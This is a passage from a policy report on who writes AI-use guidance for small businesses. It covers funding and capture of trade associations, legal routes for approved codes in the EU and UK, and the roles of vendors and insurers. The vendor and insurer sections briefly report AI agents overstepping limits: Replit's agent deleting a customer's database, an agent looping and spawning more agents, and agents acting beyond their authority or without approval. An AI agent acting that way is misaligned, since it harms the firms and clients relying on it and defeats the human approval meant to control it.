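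The trial would have to be fairly large. If 1% of filings contained an invented citation, researchers would need about 4,700 filings in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.5%. If the starting rate were 0.1%, detecting a halving would take about 47,000 in each group. The numbers needed would be higher in practice, because one careless lawyer may file many briefs. Automatic checking makes a trial of this size affordable, but many small practices work mainly in state courts, whose records are harder to collect than federal ones.

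Before and after the trial, the researchers would also ask each practice whether it had a written AI policy. If the package led many more practices to adopt a policy but invented citations were as common as in the other group, adoption would be largely symbolic. If invented citations fell even though few practices wrote a policy, the advice would have worked without one. A third group could receive the package and a 45-minute call, to test whether personal help adds anything.

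Researchers could compare California and Florida, which issued guidance before the ABA did, with states that waited, but this would be only a weak substitute for such a trial. The whole country had only 18 recorded cases involving lawyers in 2023 and 2024, too few to reveal a difference between states.

Florida has since provided a better opportunity. According to UNC Law Library, its supreme court changed the state's court rules in late May 2026 to require filers to verify that the cases they cite exist and are cited accurately. Researchers could compare Florida filings before and after the change with filings in states that have no such rule. But this would test a legal requirement, and advice that lawyers can ignore might have less effect.

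Courts may reduce the problem in the meantime by checking citations themselves, a possibility Liu, Stammbach and Henderson explore in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* If lawyers knew that courts would run a checker on every filing, they would have a strong reason to run one first, whether or not they had read any advice.

Other trades have no public filings, but researchers can still observe some of their work. A letting agents' association could send its AI guide to half its members first, and researchers posing as tenants could put the same twenty questions to every member's chatbot before and after the guide goes out. Data leaks would be harder to study because researchers would need permission to see what employees type into AI tools, and the firms that agreed would probably be the careful ones.

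## Who writes and pays for the advice?

Advice that small firms follow can still favour somebody else. Industry guidance is open to capture when AI vendors fund an association or its training, when an association's largest members draft its text, or when large companies fill the committees that write standards. None of these arrangements proves capture unless the text itself is slanted.

### A small-business group with large funders

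The Connected Commerce Council, or 3C, is a non-profit in Washington that began around 2018. On its website, 3C says its single goal is "to promote small businesses' access to essential digital technologies and tools". Five of the six directors listed there come from businesses such as a plumbing company and a jewellery maker.

Much larger companies help fund the council. Axios' *Small business holds key to tech's antitrust fate* (2021) reported that it received money from Amazon and Google, and The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill, officially* (2025) reported that the council itself lists both as funders and partners. Tech Transparency Project's *Plumbers, Pub-Keepers and Notaries*, a report by critics of the large technology companies, credits the then-new council with meeting more than 50 members of Congress in about a year.

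It is less clear how many small businesses the council speaks for. In early 2022 its website listed about 5,000 members. Politico's *Group backed by tech giants claims thousands of members* reported that 61 of the 70 it contacted said they did not belong. One owner had signed up for what looked like a webinar. The council's executive director, Rob Retzlaff, replied that every business listed had filled in a form whose terms made it a member. He said membership was free and "the barrier is very low". Both accounts may be accurate, since few people read the terms on a form. But signing up for a webinar does not show that a business supports the council's politics.

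Retzlaff's two better arguments were that technology companies' money paid for courses, research and workshops, and that without groups like his, probably no one in Congress would ask small firms about these bills. Alan Meyer, who owns a popcorn shop in Illinois and had lobbied with the council, told Politico he was sorry that Amazon and Google funded it, but that the money wasn't going to come from small businesses. Battisti and Perry's account of why associations struggle to raise subscriptions supports his point about small businesses.

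This explains why the council takes the money, but small firms might not choose the same positions, for example on competition law. In the Connected Commerce Council's *3C Expresses Disappointment at AICOA's Reintroduction* (2026), Retzlaff opposed a bill aimed at the largest technology companies and argued that dismantling their integrated services would raise prices for small businesses. Politico described the 2022 version as a ban on discriminating against rivals. Amazon and Google had an obvious interest in defeating the bill. A shop that relies on Amazon's delivery service might agree with Retzlaff, but one whose products compete with Amazon's might want the bill to pass.

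Companies that train small firms can also use those contacts for lobbying. In 2025 Google emailed small businesses and asked them to sign a petition, written by the council, against a Californian privacy bill on which Google had taken no public position. The Markup found that Google had sent a similar appeal the year before to a mailing list of businesses that had taken part in its training programme, Grow with Google.

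The council declined to answer The Markup's questions but said owners were "deeply concerned" about losing the ability to advertise online. Google's filings in California showed no payment to the council for lobbying, but they did show almost $100,000 to the California Chamber of Commerce, which openly opposed the bill and would not discuss the payments.

### An AI playbook for lawmakers

The Connected Commerce Council published an AI policy playbook in 2026. The playbook's companion website, *AI at Work*, sets out five guidelines. The first calls for a single national framework that would override state AI laws. The others call for rules in proportion to risk, rules that can adapt to new technology, compliance guidance that small firms can understand, and protection of those firms' ability to use AI.

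All five guidelines are requests to lawmakers. They contain no advice for a florist on what to keep out of a chatbot, and no request that vendors disclose or test anything, although small firms depend on vendors for both. The site illustrates the benefits of AI with a maker of breast-pump bags that uses tools from Google, Amazon and an accounting company, two of which fund the council.

The council also offers practical help. Connected Commerce Council's *3C Brings Chicago Small Businesses Together for AI Workshop and Advocacy Conversation* (2026) describes an October evening at which owners learned to use AI and then heard from three others who had taken their views to policymakers. All three praised digital tools. One was Michael Salvatore, whose bike shop and café had been featured a year earlier in Google's *New funding and training to support U.S. small business growth and innovation*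 (2025). Owners who hear only from satisfied users won't learn what went wrong for other users, though Salvatore may well find the tools as useful as he says.

### Apple's money and Google's course

ACT, also called the App Association, represents companies that make apps. Apple provides more than half of its funding, according to a September 2022 Bloomberg investigation summarised by PYMNTS, a payments news site. Four former employees told Bloomberg that Apple also influenced the association's policy positions. Many of its members have complaints about Apple, which controls the store where they sell their apps. ACT told Bloomberg that it was not beholden to Apple.

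The App Association (ACT) has a mixed record on AI. In *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), its response to the first draft of the EU code for model developers, ACT asked for lighter paperwork for small firms, ready-made templates and permission for small firms to withhold sensitive information. Few small deployers would gain from these changes, because the code covers companies that develop general-purpose models. A small deployer might even lose, since a small developer could withhold information about a model the deployer uses.

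But ACT also proposed that deployers should receive documents explaining what a tool is for, whether it supports human work or replaces it, and which legal requirements it meets, along with enough information to assess its quality and performance. The manager of the letting agency needed this information when choosing a chatbot. ACT asked for this disclosure even though Apple, which funds ACT, also develops AI models and might have to provide it.

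Google's charitable arm pays for the US Chamber of Commerce's AI training. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber and U.S. Chamber Foundation Launch Small Business B(AI)sics Initiative* (2025) gives a target of 40,000 owners in three years, through online lessons and more than 1,500 state and local partners. That is less than 1% of American firms with employees, but most associations could not reach so many alone. Google's statement in the announcement came from its vice president for government affairs and public policy, whose job is to deal with lawmakers. This suggests that Google expects the programme to help with more than sales.

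### When large members write the text

The Advertising Association's guide was written with technology companies but no small-business body. Its small-firm version lacks advice on checking AI suppliers. This omission suits the suppliers, but it is hard to tell whether it reflects industry capture or careless editing.

However, the same working group kept that advice in the full guide, whose readers include the largest advertisers and buy far more AI. A supplier that wanted to protect its sales would have removed the advice there first. More likely, somebody shortened the guide without asking what a small agency needs. A small agency's owner in the working group might have noticed that the advice was missing.

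Large members can also skew the advice without trying to gain from it. If everyone in the drafting group has a legal department, the group may not consider who would read a contract at a firm of six people.

### Who sits on the European AI committee

JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, writes standards to support the EU's AI Act. If a provider follows the finished standards, authorities will presume that it complies with the requirements of the Act that those standards cover.

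Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members of the committee in its report *Bias baked in* (2025). Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% of the total, according to Euronews (2025). Civil society made up 9%, or about 13 people. Microsoft and IBM had four members each, Google had at least three and Amazon had two, so these four American companies had about as many members as all of civil society.

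The count of 143 is incomplete. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 experts contribute through the committee's five working groups and national standards bodies, so the 143 may be only a seventh of those involved, and the others could be a different mix. But *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) also describes the members as coming largely from industry, with others held back by a lack of resources or awareness.

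Bram Vranken, a researcher at the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, argues in *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) that the large technology companies favour light rules that are difficult to enforce. The European Commission (2025) replied that participants in the work include consumer, trade-union and children's-rights organisations, and that several of its officials follow it, which is more than usual. The group then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions and put the complaint to the Commission's president in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

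Time is probably the largest burden of taking part. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that multinationals can maintain teams of experienced standards experts, while small firms, charities and academics struggle to keep up. If one employee of the letting agency with 12 staff spends a day a week on a committee, that takes 1.7% of the firm's working time. A company with 12,000 staff could send four people full time and use 0.03%.

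Small firms have cheaper options. ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) points out that anyone in a member country can comment on a draft during its public enquiry without joining a standards body. This saves the travel, but the owner still has to understand a long technical text, and by that stage the committee has settled the draft's structure. The EU also helps to fund Small Business Standards, an association that sends experts to European committees on behalf of small firms. This is more realistic than expecting owners to read drafts themselves, because one expert can represent thousands of firms.

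Reading the finished standards costs money too. The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in free access to harmonised standards, which support EU law. ISO and its sister organisation IEC have since gone to court to resist free access.

National standards bodies vote on the final text, so corporate members don't control the result outright. The numbers also don't show which sentences a company changed. Vranken worries that the standards will be too weak. Small deployers also face the risk that experts from companies with compliance departments will write requirements that are sensible for those companies but unaffordable for a firm of 12. A large vendor has little reason to object, since the same requirements would burden its smaller competitors.

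### Small firms that want more from vendors

Associations don't always take the vendors' side. In June 2026 Britain's Federation of Small Businesses (FSB) called for "model cards", documents in which a developer describes what a model is for, how it performed in tests and where it is unreliable. It also wanted stronger protection for small firms' data and intellectual property (Clark, 2026, *FSB Calls For AI "Model Cards" For Small Firms*).

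The FSB reports that 55% of small British firms use AI, up from 20% in 2023, and that wider use could add £42 billion a year to the economy. Its 55% figure is about twice the ONS figure for the smallest firms, so the FSB may be as prone to high estimates as other business groups. It also argues that firms hesitate to use AI because they don't trust what vendors do with their data, and it wants vendors to help fix this.

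The FSB and 3C both say they speak for small businesses and want more of them to use AI. The FSB's proposals put duties on vendors, while 3C's guidelines concentrate on limiting regulation. Funding may explain the difference, since small firms pay subscriptions to the FSB and technology companies help fund 3C. Politics may also explain it, because British firms don't face 50 sets of state laws.

Model cards would help less than the FSB might hope. A card describes the model, but the letting agency buys a product that another company has built on it. Few owners would know how to interpret the test results either. An association could explain to its members which results matter in their trade, but it would need someone with the skills to do that.

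The main defence of letting industry write the advice is that practitioners know what will work. There is good evidence for this outside AI. Small caterers helped Britain's food regulator turn hazard analysis into a kitchen diary, and a trade association in Minnesota told researchers what repair shops needed. Vendors also know useful things, such as which default settings expose a customer's files.

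In both cases, though, practitioners advised and somebody else had the final say. The regulator could listen to a caterer who said nobody would fill in a long form, and still insist that chicken be properly cooked. An association that wants vendors' knowledge could likewise invite them to comment on a draft and leave the decisions to its small-firm members.

### Opposing a law and giving good advice

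An association can oppose a law and still tell its members how to use AI safely. A restaurant association, for example, might lobby against a new hygiene rule while teaching its members to keep their fridges cold. Lobbying reflects what an association wants from government, so it is poor evidence of how good its safety guide is.

American business groups have lobbied hard on AI. Richards (2025), a policy director at the US Chamber of Commerce, supported a ten-year halt to the enforcement of state AI laws, a proposal the Senate rejected 99 to 1. *Small Businesses Take AI Wins to Capitol Hill* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) reports that members of the Chamber's Small Business Council visited Congress in October 2026 to ask for one national framework instead of "a patchwork of 50 different rules". A small firm that sells in twenty states has good reason to want one set of rules, but the halt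 would have stopped enforcement of the state rules before Congress had agreed on a replacement.

Some of the claims about costs need checking. In a letter supporting the halt, U.S. Black Chambers (2025) cites an estimate that California's rules on automated decisions would cost each business $21,874 to $32,810 in the first year, but acknowledges that the estimate came before California made the rules less burdensome. The estimate is also unlikely to apply to a corner shop, because the privacy law behind the rules generally exempts businesses with revenue below about $26 million unless they trade in personal data or handle a lot of it.

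The Connected Commerce Council objects that Colorado's law creates serious costs for "even the smallest businesses" that use AI to screen job applications. The version passed in 2024 excused many businesses using AI with fewer than 50 staff from its most demanding duties, including a risk-management programme and yearly impact assessments, though they still had to tell applicants about the AI.

Lobbying can distort an association's guidance on a law it opposes. The association may exaggerate the burden of complying to win support for repeal, or leave the law out because it hopes the law won't last. Either would mislead an owner who has to comply now. The Chamber's hiring guide leaves out New York City's audit rule, though there is no evidence that its lobbying was the reason.

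### A test of the content

A guide shaped by vendors' interests is most likely to leave out advice that would reduce their sales, such as delaying adoption, doing a task without AI, or testing a vendor's claims before relying on them. CSET's work for small organisations includes all three, so other guides can be compared against it.

CSET has no AI to sell, but it isn't free of influence. It began in 2019 with a large grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about the dangers of advanced AI. Such a funder might prefer too much caution to too little. CSET's advice on delay may reflect that preference, but its advice to test a product before buying would suit any customer.

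| Guidance | Advice to wait, refrain or limit use | Advice to check the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Treats "not yet" as a respectable answer and advises against automating whole business processes | Examine the vendor's documents and run tests |
| ISED | Consider whether AI suits the task at all | For riskier uses, choose a vendor that has tested the product |
| Advertising Association, full guide | Keep systems out of use if they cannot reliably avoid harmful outputs | Check data handling, terms and rights to training data |
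| Advertising Association, small-firm version | Rule omitted | None |
| Cyber Readiness Institute, generative AI guide | Keep confidential information out of public tools | Ten questions for vendors and other partners |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce, hiring guide | None in its four steps | None; recommends a LinkedIn product |

CSET tells owners that they might do better to wait, and none of the four guides from industry bodies and non-profits goes that far. But the Advertising Association's full guide and the Cyber Readiness Institute's guide do include advice that a vendor might dislike. The institute's advice is more surprising, because its guide lists Microsoft's Copilot among the public tools that should not receive confidential information, and Microsoft's chief executive was one of the institute's founding co-chairs. Microsoft may lose little from this, since a firm that gives up a free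 chatbot could buy a business subscription from Microsoft instead.

A council of small-business organisations helped two government agencies write the Australian guide, which includes a checklist of questions about vendors. A small-business group can evidently endorse awkward questions for vendors, at least when it writes with a partner that has no sponsor to please.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's hiring guide does worst. The same website for small businesses carries an article about Google's AI shopping tools, which opens by summarizing their benefits as better contact with customers, easier transactions and more useful data. The summary gives no reason to wait and no way to check whether the tools deliver these benefits. Google funds the Chamber's AI training, but business websites often cover new products this uncritically without being paid to.

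When an association doesn't advise its members to test AI products before buying them, that is stronger evidence of capture than when it doesn't advise them to wait. An association may sincerely believe, as the FSB seems to, that members who wait will lose customers. But that belief is no reason to leave out advice on testing, because even an owner who is keen to use AI wants to know whether a product works.

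Comparing one association's guides with each other would reveal more than comparing different associations. If the Chamber warned about bias in hiring tools from companies that don't sponsor it, but omitted the warning for its sponsors' tools, haste could no longer explain the omission.

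## What happens when the law gives association guidance a formal role?

An owner who follows an ordinary association guide cannot be sure that an inspector will agree with it. The owner can be more confident if a public authority has approved the guide. European food law, data protection law and a British scheme for local inspectors all allow some form of official approval. The EU's AI Act encourages codes of conduct but gives them much less legal force.

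### Food hygiene guides

The EU's main food hygiene law, *Regulation (EC) No 852/2004* (2004), leaves it to each food trade to write its own guide to good practice. A bakers' association, for example, can explain how to apply HACCP in a bakery. The association must consult others whose interests the guide may substantially affect, such as food authorities and consumer groups.

According to *Guides to Good Hygiene Practice*, from the Food Safety Authority of Ireland (FSAI), the FSAI and the other authority responsible for the trade check that a guide is consistent with EU law and practical for firms to carry out. They then send a recommendation to a government department, which decides whether to recognise the guide. Recognised guides go on an EU register that inspectors and firms can consult. The practicality check would be worth copying for AI guidance.

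Using a recognised guide is voluntary. *Regulation (EC) No 852/2004* allows firms to use one "as an aid to compliance", but a café that has the guide can still fail an inspection. The guide does let the owner and the inspector work from the same text, and British inspectors are expected to take recognised guides into account. The association doesn't need its own system for checking members, because inspectors already visit them, as they do cafés that use the regulator's own Safer Food, Better Business pack.

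### A data protection code for private investigators

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept a version of after leaving the EU, has a more demanding procedure. Under Article 40, an association can write a code that explains what the law requires in its trade, and the data protection authority decides whether to approve it. Under Article 41, an independent body accredited by the authority must then monitor the private firms that join. That body must act against firms that break the code, suspending or excluding them if necessary, and tell the authority what it has done.

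A firm can use its membership as evidence that it complies with the GDPR, and the authority must consider membership when it decides whether to fine the firm and how much. Membership doesn't prevent an investigation.

The Association of British Investigators (ABI), whose members trace people and gather evidence for court cases, wrote Britain's first code of this kind to come from a trade. According to WAPI's *UK*, a notice from a world association of investigators, the ABI spent four weeks collecting comments from members and others, revised the draft, and then consulted investigators outside the association.

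The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection authority, approved the code on 15 October 2024. *The Association of British Investigators Limited UK GDPR Code of Conduct* (ICO, 2024) lists what the code covers, including practical questions such as how to establish a legal basis for using someone's data and when an investigator who traces a person needs consent to pass on the details. A general guide to the GDPR would be unlikely to cover the second question.

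The code then needed a monitoring body. The ICO accredited SSAIB, a certification company for the security trade, on 5 December 2025, almost 14 months after it approved the code. SSAIB planned to take its first applications from May 2026, according to Professional Security's *GDPR accreditation*. So no investigator could join under independent monitoring for about a year and a half after the code was approved.

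Clients may give investigators their main reason to join the code. The SRA's *New code of conduct for investigators*, a notice from the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales, tells law firms about the code and describes the legal profession as the largest user of investigators' services. If solicitors began to hire only investigators who had joined, most others would probably join quickly, much as firms obtained Cyber Essentials certificates to win contracts.

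### How many GDPR codes exist?

The GDPR has applied since May 2018, but associations have produced few codes. The European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) counted two EU-wide codes and six national ones. The European Data Protection Board's register, *Codes of conduct*, now lists at least 27, three of which apply across borders. The rise may be smaller than it looks, because the Commission counted only the codes it had information about. A map from France's data protection authority, CNIL, *GDPR codes of conduct* (2026), shows 21, including a few that are hard to find in the register. Together, the register and the map contain about 30 codes for the whole European Economic Area.

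The register lists each code's owner and monitoring body but not its members, so it doesn't show how many firms have joined. Some of the codes aren't for businesses. The EDPB lists one for Danish parish councils and another for a group of Portuguese municipalities.

A few codes suit small firms. Poland has a code for small medical facilities as well as one from its hospital federation, and the EDPB's register lists an Austrian code for bookkeepers and payroll clerks. No code in the register has AI in its title.

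Businesses told the Commission that codes could be a cheap way to comply, since each one fits a particular trade. They blamed the low number of codes on burdensome requirements, including the need for a monitoring body, on slow approval, and on a lack of engagement from data protection authorities. EU Cloud CoC's *Echoes of Synergy* reports that SCOPE Europe, which monitors two of the codes, also wants clearer procedures and more encouragement from authorities. SCOPE Europe has an interest in more codes, but the ABI's long wait for a monitoring body supports the complaint about burdens.

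The cost of monitoring is a particular problem for a code with few members. Suppose a monitoring body needs £60,000 a year. If 600 firms join, each pays £100, but if 60 join, each pays £1,000. The first firms to consider joining therefore face the highest price. In return they get some protection against fines, but a firm with six staff may never expect to be fined.

Austria's record suggests that an association's resources also matter. Six of the 27 codes in the register are Austrian, and three of those come wholly or partly from sections of the Austrian Economic Chamber, which businesses must join by law. A chamber with compulsory fees can pay for a long approval process more easily than an association that relies on voluntary subscriptions.

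An association could use Article 40 for AI without waiting for a new law. A code for British letting agents could specify which tenant records staff may enter into a chatbot and which terms the vendor contract must include. The code would address data leaks, but it couldn't cover a chatbot that misstates the office's opening hours, because data protection law doesn't govern that mistake.

### Advice that binds other inspectors

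Britain's Primary Authority scheme began in 2009 to address the problem of councils giving conflicting advice about what is lawful to firms that trade in several places. Under the scheme, a firm forms a legal partnership with one local authority, whose advice other councils must respect. Parliament later opened the scheme to trade associations, so a small firm can receive the advice through its association without arranging its own partnership.

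The process has four main steps:

1. The association chooses a local authority with relevant expertise and agrees which areas of law the partnership will cover. The authority can charge enough to recover its costs.
2. The association usually drafts guidance or asks a question, and the authority issues "assured advice" once it is satisfied that the answer is correct. The Association of Convenience Stores has obtained such advice on selling alcohol and other age-restricted goods.
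3. Members covered by the partnership follow the advice, and local inspectors visit them as usual.
4. An inspector elsewhere who wants to take enforcement action against one of these firms must normally notify the primary authority first. If the action contradicts its advice, the primary authority can block it. The inspector's council can appeal, and it can act at once to prevent serious harm.

This gives a small firm more certainty than a food guide or a GDPR code. A letting agents' association could ask a council's trading standards officers, who enforce consumer law locally, to approve a notice telling tenants that they are talking to a machine. A member in another county that used the notice as advised could then be fairly confident that its own council would accept it too.

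But the scheme doesn't bind the ICO or the CMA, and it can't stop a tenant from suing. The association would still need separate advice on confidential records and discrimination, two of the main risks. It would also have to find trading standards officers who understand AI agents well enough to approve rules for them.

### What the AI Act says about codes and small firms

The AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants, and sets detailed requirements for them. SpringLex's *Article 95 Codes of conduct for voluntary application of specific requirements* (2024) reproduces the article that encourages firms to apply some of those requirements voluntarily to other AI systems, which would normally include a letting agency's chatbot. The article also encourages codes on subjects such as staff training, for deployers as well as developers, and lets associations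 write them.

Unlike the GDPR, Article 95 doesn't require an authority to approve a code or an independent body to monitor it. Firms that join a code also aren't presumed to comply with the Act or promised a smaller fine. According to Hannes Snellman's *Codes of conduct and guidelines*, a recital says that codes should have clear objectives and performance indicators. Recitals explain the law but aren't binding, so an association could publish a code that has neither.

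*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act, and most of the changes took effect on 27 July 2026. Codes under Article 95 remain voluntary, but officials who encourage them must now consider the needs of "small mid-cap" companies, which have fewer than 750 staff, as well as those of smaller firms. This may make a code less useful to the smallest firms, because a company with 700 employees can cope with paperwork that a shop with four cannot.

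Article 4 changed more. It used to require providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge to use AI sensibly. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking into account what staff already know and how they will use the system. They don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Lawmakers said the old duty did not suit every type of firm and was especially burdensome for smaller ones.

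The new duty should be easier to meet with an association's help. A bakery could send its staff on a half-hour course run by its trade body, and that would probably count as a measure. Forwarding a guide that staff never read might also count, so symbolic adoption is a greater risk than before. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, which associations could rewrite for their own trades.

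Article 62, on support for small firms, did not change. It requires governments to offer these firms training, answer their questions and help them take part in writing standards. The EU's AI Office must provide templates and a single information website. None of this gives associations a formal role, although governments could use them to reach small firms.

The amendments postponed the detailed rules for hiring software until 2 December 2027, so an employers' association has about a year to explain them to its members.

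### Has any association written an AI Act code?

No industry association appears to have published a code that it presents as an Article 95 code. Unlike the GDPR, the Act doesn't set up a register of such codes, so one may exist in a single country or trade with little notice. FEDMA, which represents data and marketing associations in Europe, lists an "Ethical AI-Powered Marketing Charter" among its projects, but this isn't necessarily an Article 95 code.

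The consultancy AI & Partners acted sooner. Its *EU AI Act Code of Conduct* (2024) came out in August 2024, the month the Act entered into force, and is meant to support voluntary application of the Act's requirements. Under the code, all deployers, whatever the risk of their AI, should carry out impact assessments and regular audits, keep comprehensive records, and consult groups such as civil society organisations and affected communities. That is far too much for a florist with a chatbot. A florists' association would probably have recognised this, which is a good argument for having a trade body write the code.

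The Act also provides for codes of practice, which have more legal weight. In June 2026 the European Commission published one on labelling AI-generated content. Deployers that must label such content can sign the code as a way to comply, according to its *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*. This could help a small advertising agency that makes realistic fake videos.

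The Commission organised the work on that code, so it isn't an association's text. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* explains that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assess the code's adequacy after publication. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission can replace an inadequate code with binding common rules, whereas Article 95 has no such provision.

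| Arrangement | Who approves the text | Who checks firms | What a firm gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food hygiene guide | National authorities | Food inspectors | An aid to compliance |
| GDPR code | Data protection authority | Accredited monitoring body; the authority can still investigate | Evidence of compliance, which may reduce a fine |
| Primary Authority advice | One local authority | Local inspectors | Protection from local enforcement that contradicts the advice |
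| AI Act code of conduct (Article 95) | Nobody | Nobody, unless the code provides for it | No specific legal benefit |

### Certainty for firms and the risk of weak rules

Approval would help most when an owner is willing to act but unsure what the law requires. One page of approved guidance for letting agents could replace several documents, and the owner wouldn't have to judge whether the association had understood the law.

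An authority could approve a weak rule that firms then use as a defence, and a mistake in the rule can do more harm the more certainty approval gives those firms. Suppose an association's approved guide tells letting agents to test a chatbot with 30 questions before launch. A later study finds that a popular chatbot gives worse answers to applicants with foreign names, which 30 questions would never have revealed. Under a GDPR code, the ICO could still investigate any misuse of personal data. But if the rule were assured advice under Primary Authority, a local inspector who wanted more testing might have to wait until the primary authority changed its advice.

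Gardhouse and colleagues see a similar danger in the AI Act. They argue that industry's role in writing standards and the discretion left to providers could weaken the Act's constraints on AI agents. An association that drafts a code also decides what to leave out, and an official reviewing the code may notice a bad rule more easily than a missing one. The British culture ministry evidently reviewed the Advertising Association's guide for small firms, though not for formal approval, and the guide still lacks advice on AI suppliers.

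Money could also influence the approver. A council that charges an association for Primary Authority advice recovers only its costs, but it may still avoid being stricter than other councils for fear of losing the partnership. The duty to consult consumer groups on food guides is a useful safeguard because those groups have no fee to lose. Tenants' groups could be consulted in the same way on an AI code for the letting trade.

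Slow approval can also leave guidance out of date. The delay did little harm to the investigators' code because the rules on consent change slowly, but a list of what AI agents can and cannot do might be out of date before the monitoring body opened for applications. An association could seek approval only for lasting rules, such as those on an agent's permissions, and publish its advice on particular products separately. Members would have less legal protection when they followed the product advice, but the association could correct it within a week.

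## Would AI vendors, insurers, customers or regulators do it better?

An association can't make anyone follow its advice. Other organisations have more power over how a small firm uses AI. Vendors control the settings, insurers decide which losses to pay for, large customers can take their business elsewhere, and regulators can impose fines.

### What vendors can build in

Replit's agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database in July 2025, and within days Replit began automatically separating customers' test databases from their live ones. If a guide had recommended the same precaution, each customer would have had to decide to follow it. That same month, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which it had trained to ask permission before consequential actions such as purchases.

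Vendors can weaken protections just as quickly. In August 2025, Anthropic changed its consumer terms so that it could train on chats from free and personal accounts unless users opted out. The change did not apply to business accounts, so two bookkeepers could use the same model under different rules for their clients' data, depending on the type of account each had.

General vendors also know little about each customer's trade. Koch and Wellbrock argue in *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) that a firm can license a platform but cannot outsource its knowledge of how its own invoices and customer exceptions work. An AI developer can predict that a purchase needs approval, but is less likely to know that, for a letting agency, promising a flat to the wrong applicant is much worse than rescheduling a viewing.

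Koch and Wellbrock describe a "prepare-and-approve" agent, which drafts emails or bookings and waits for a person to confirm them. This would be a good default for small firms, but vendors that charge by usage have a reason to prefer fewer interruptions. Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, gives an insurer's example of a quoting agent that gets stuck in a loop, launches more agents and runs up charges. A low default spending limit would prevent most of that loss but also reduce the vendor's income.

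Vendors' terms leave most of the remaining risk with the customer. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Other model developers offer comparable terms. Under such a limit, a bookkeeping firm that pays £25 a month for each of five staff to use an AI tool could recover at most £1,500 from the vendor, even if the tool's errors cost clients £40,000 in tax penalties.

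The main exception is intellectual property. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google all agree to protect business customers against infringement claims, so vendors can accept more risk when they choose to. A firm with five staff lacks the bargaining power to get the same protection against claims of discrimination or defamation.

### What insurers exclude and what they will cover

Until recently, most American business insurance policies didn't mention AI, so they could cover AI losses that nobody had priced. The Insurance Services Office (unrelated to the ISO behind ISO/IEC 42001) wrote standard exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add from January 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the broadest one removes general liability cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims arising from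 generative AI.

Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* describes a contractor who uses AI for only one estimate and does the rest of the job conventionally. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the insurer could refuse to pay.

Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, counted 4,078 state records of such exclusions through July, of which 2,369 were in force. About 97% concerned types of insurance that contractors and small businesses commonly buy. State regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from large insurers' subsidiaries, according to a news report that CSIS cites.

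An insurer that files an exclusion may use it but doesn't have to. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) names AIG, Chubb and Travelers among the insurers that had filed by April, but the "thousands" in its title is a count of filings, not policies. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. In July, someone who helped write the standard exclusions told Insurance Journal he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

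The standard exclusions also don't apply to some of the harms that small firms are most likely to cause. According to an industry analysis reproduced by CSIS, firms could still insure against AI-related privacy breaches through cyber insurance, and against discrimination by hiring tools through employment insurance. Many small firms have neither type of insurance.

Some insurers now sell the AI liability cover that others are removing. In March 2026, HSB, a specialist insurer owned by Munich Re, announced this cover for small and medium-sized firms. Other insurers will add it to their own policies once regulators approve it. In one of HSB's examples, an appliance shop's employee uses a chatbot to write instructions for installing a dishwasher, and they cause a leak that damages a home.

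Cowbell's policy, available from 1 January 2027, goes further. It covers "AI incidents", which include an agent exceeding its authority or acting without a required approval, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). Bacudo gives the example of a bookkeeping agent that files clients' tax returns with outdated rates and no human review.

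Some AI insurance does not suit small deployers. CSIS notes that AXA XL's 2024 addition to its cyber insurance covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that use services such as ChatGPT. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, mostly using insurers' public statements. They warn that actual policy wording may cover less than the marketing suggests.

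### Do insurers make firms safer?

An insurer can change what a firm does by asking questions before agreeing to cover it. The insurer Cowbell assesses how a business monitors its AI tools, what authority the tools have and what controls govern them. An owner answering such questions may realise that an AI agent can pay suppliers without approval. Depending on the answers, the insurer can charge more or refuse cover.

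Cyber insurance has a mixed record of reducing risk. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits worried insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, a standard precaution. But Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that cyber insurers largely failed to reduce their customers' risk. Insurers relied on questionnaires that missed how firms had set up their safeguards, and mostly based premiums on revenue or industry, so careful firms gained little. An insurer that demanded closer checks risked losing customers to a competitor.

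*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insurers as private regulators, cites examples of insurers enforcing safety codes and of insurers encouraging box-checking. Insurers can spread a precaution that is easy to name, even if they can't tell how well each firm applies it. For AI, one such precaution might be "a person approves every payment".

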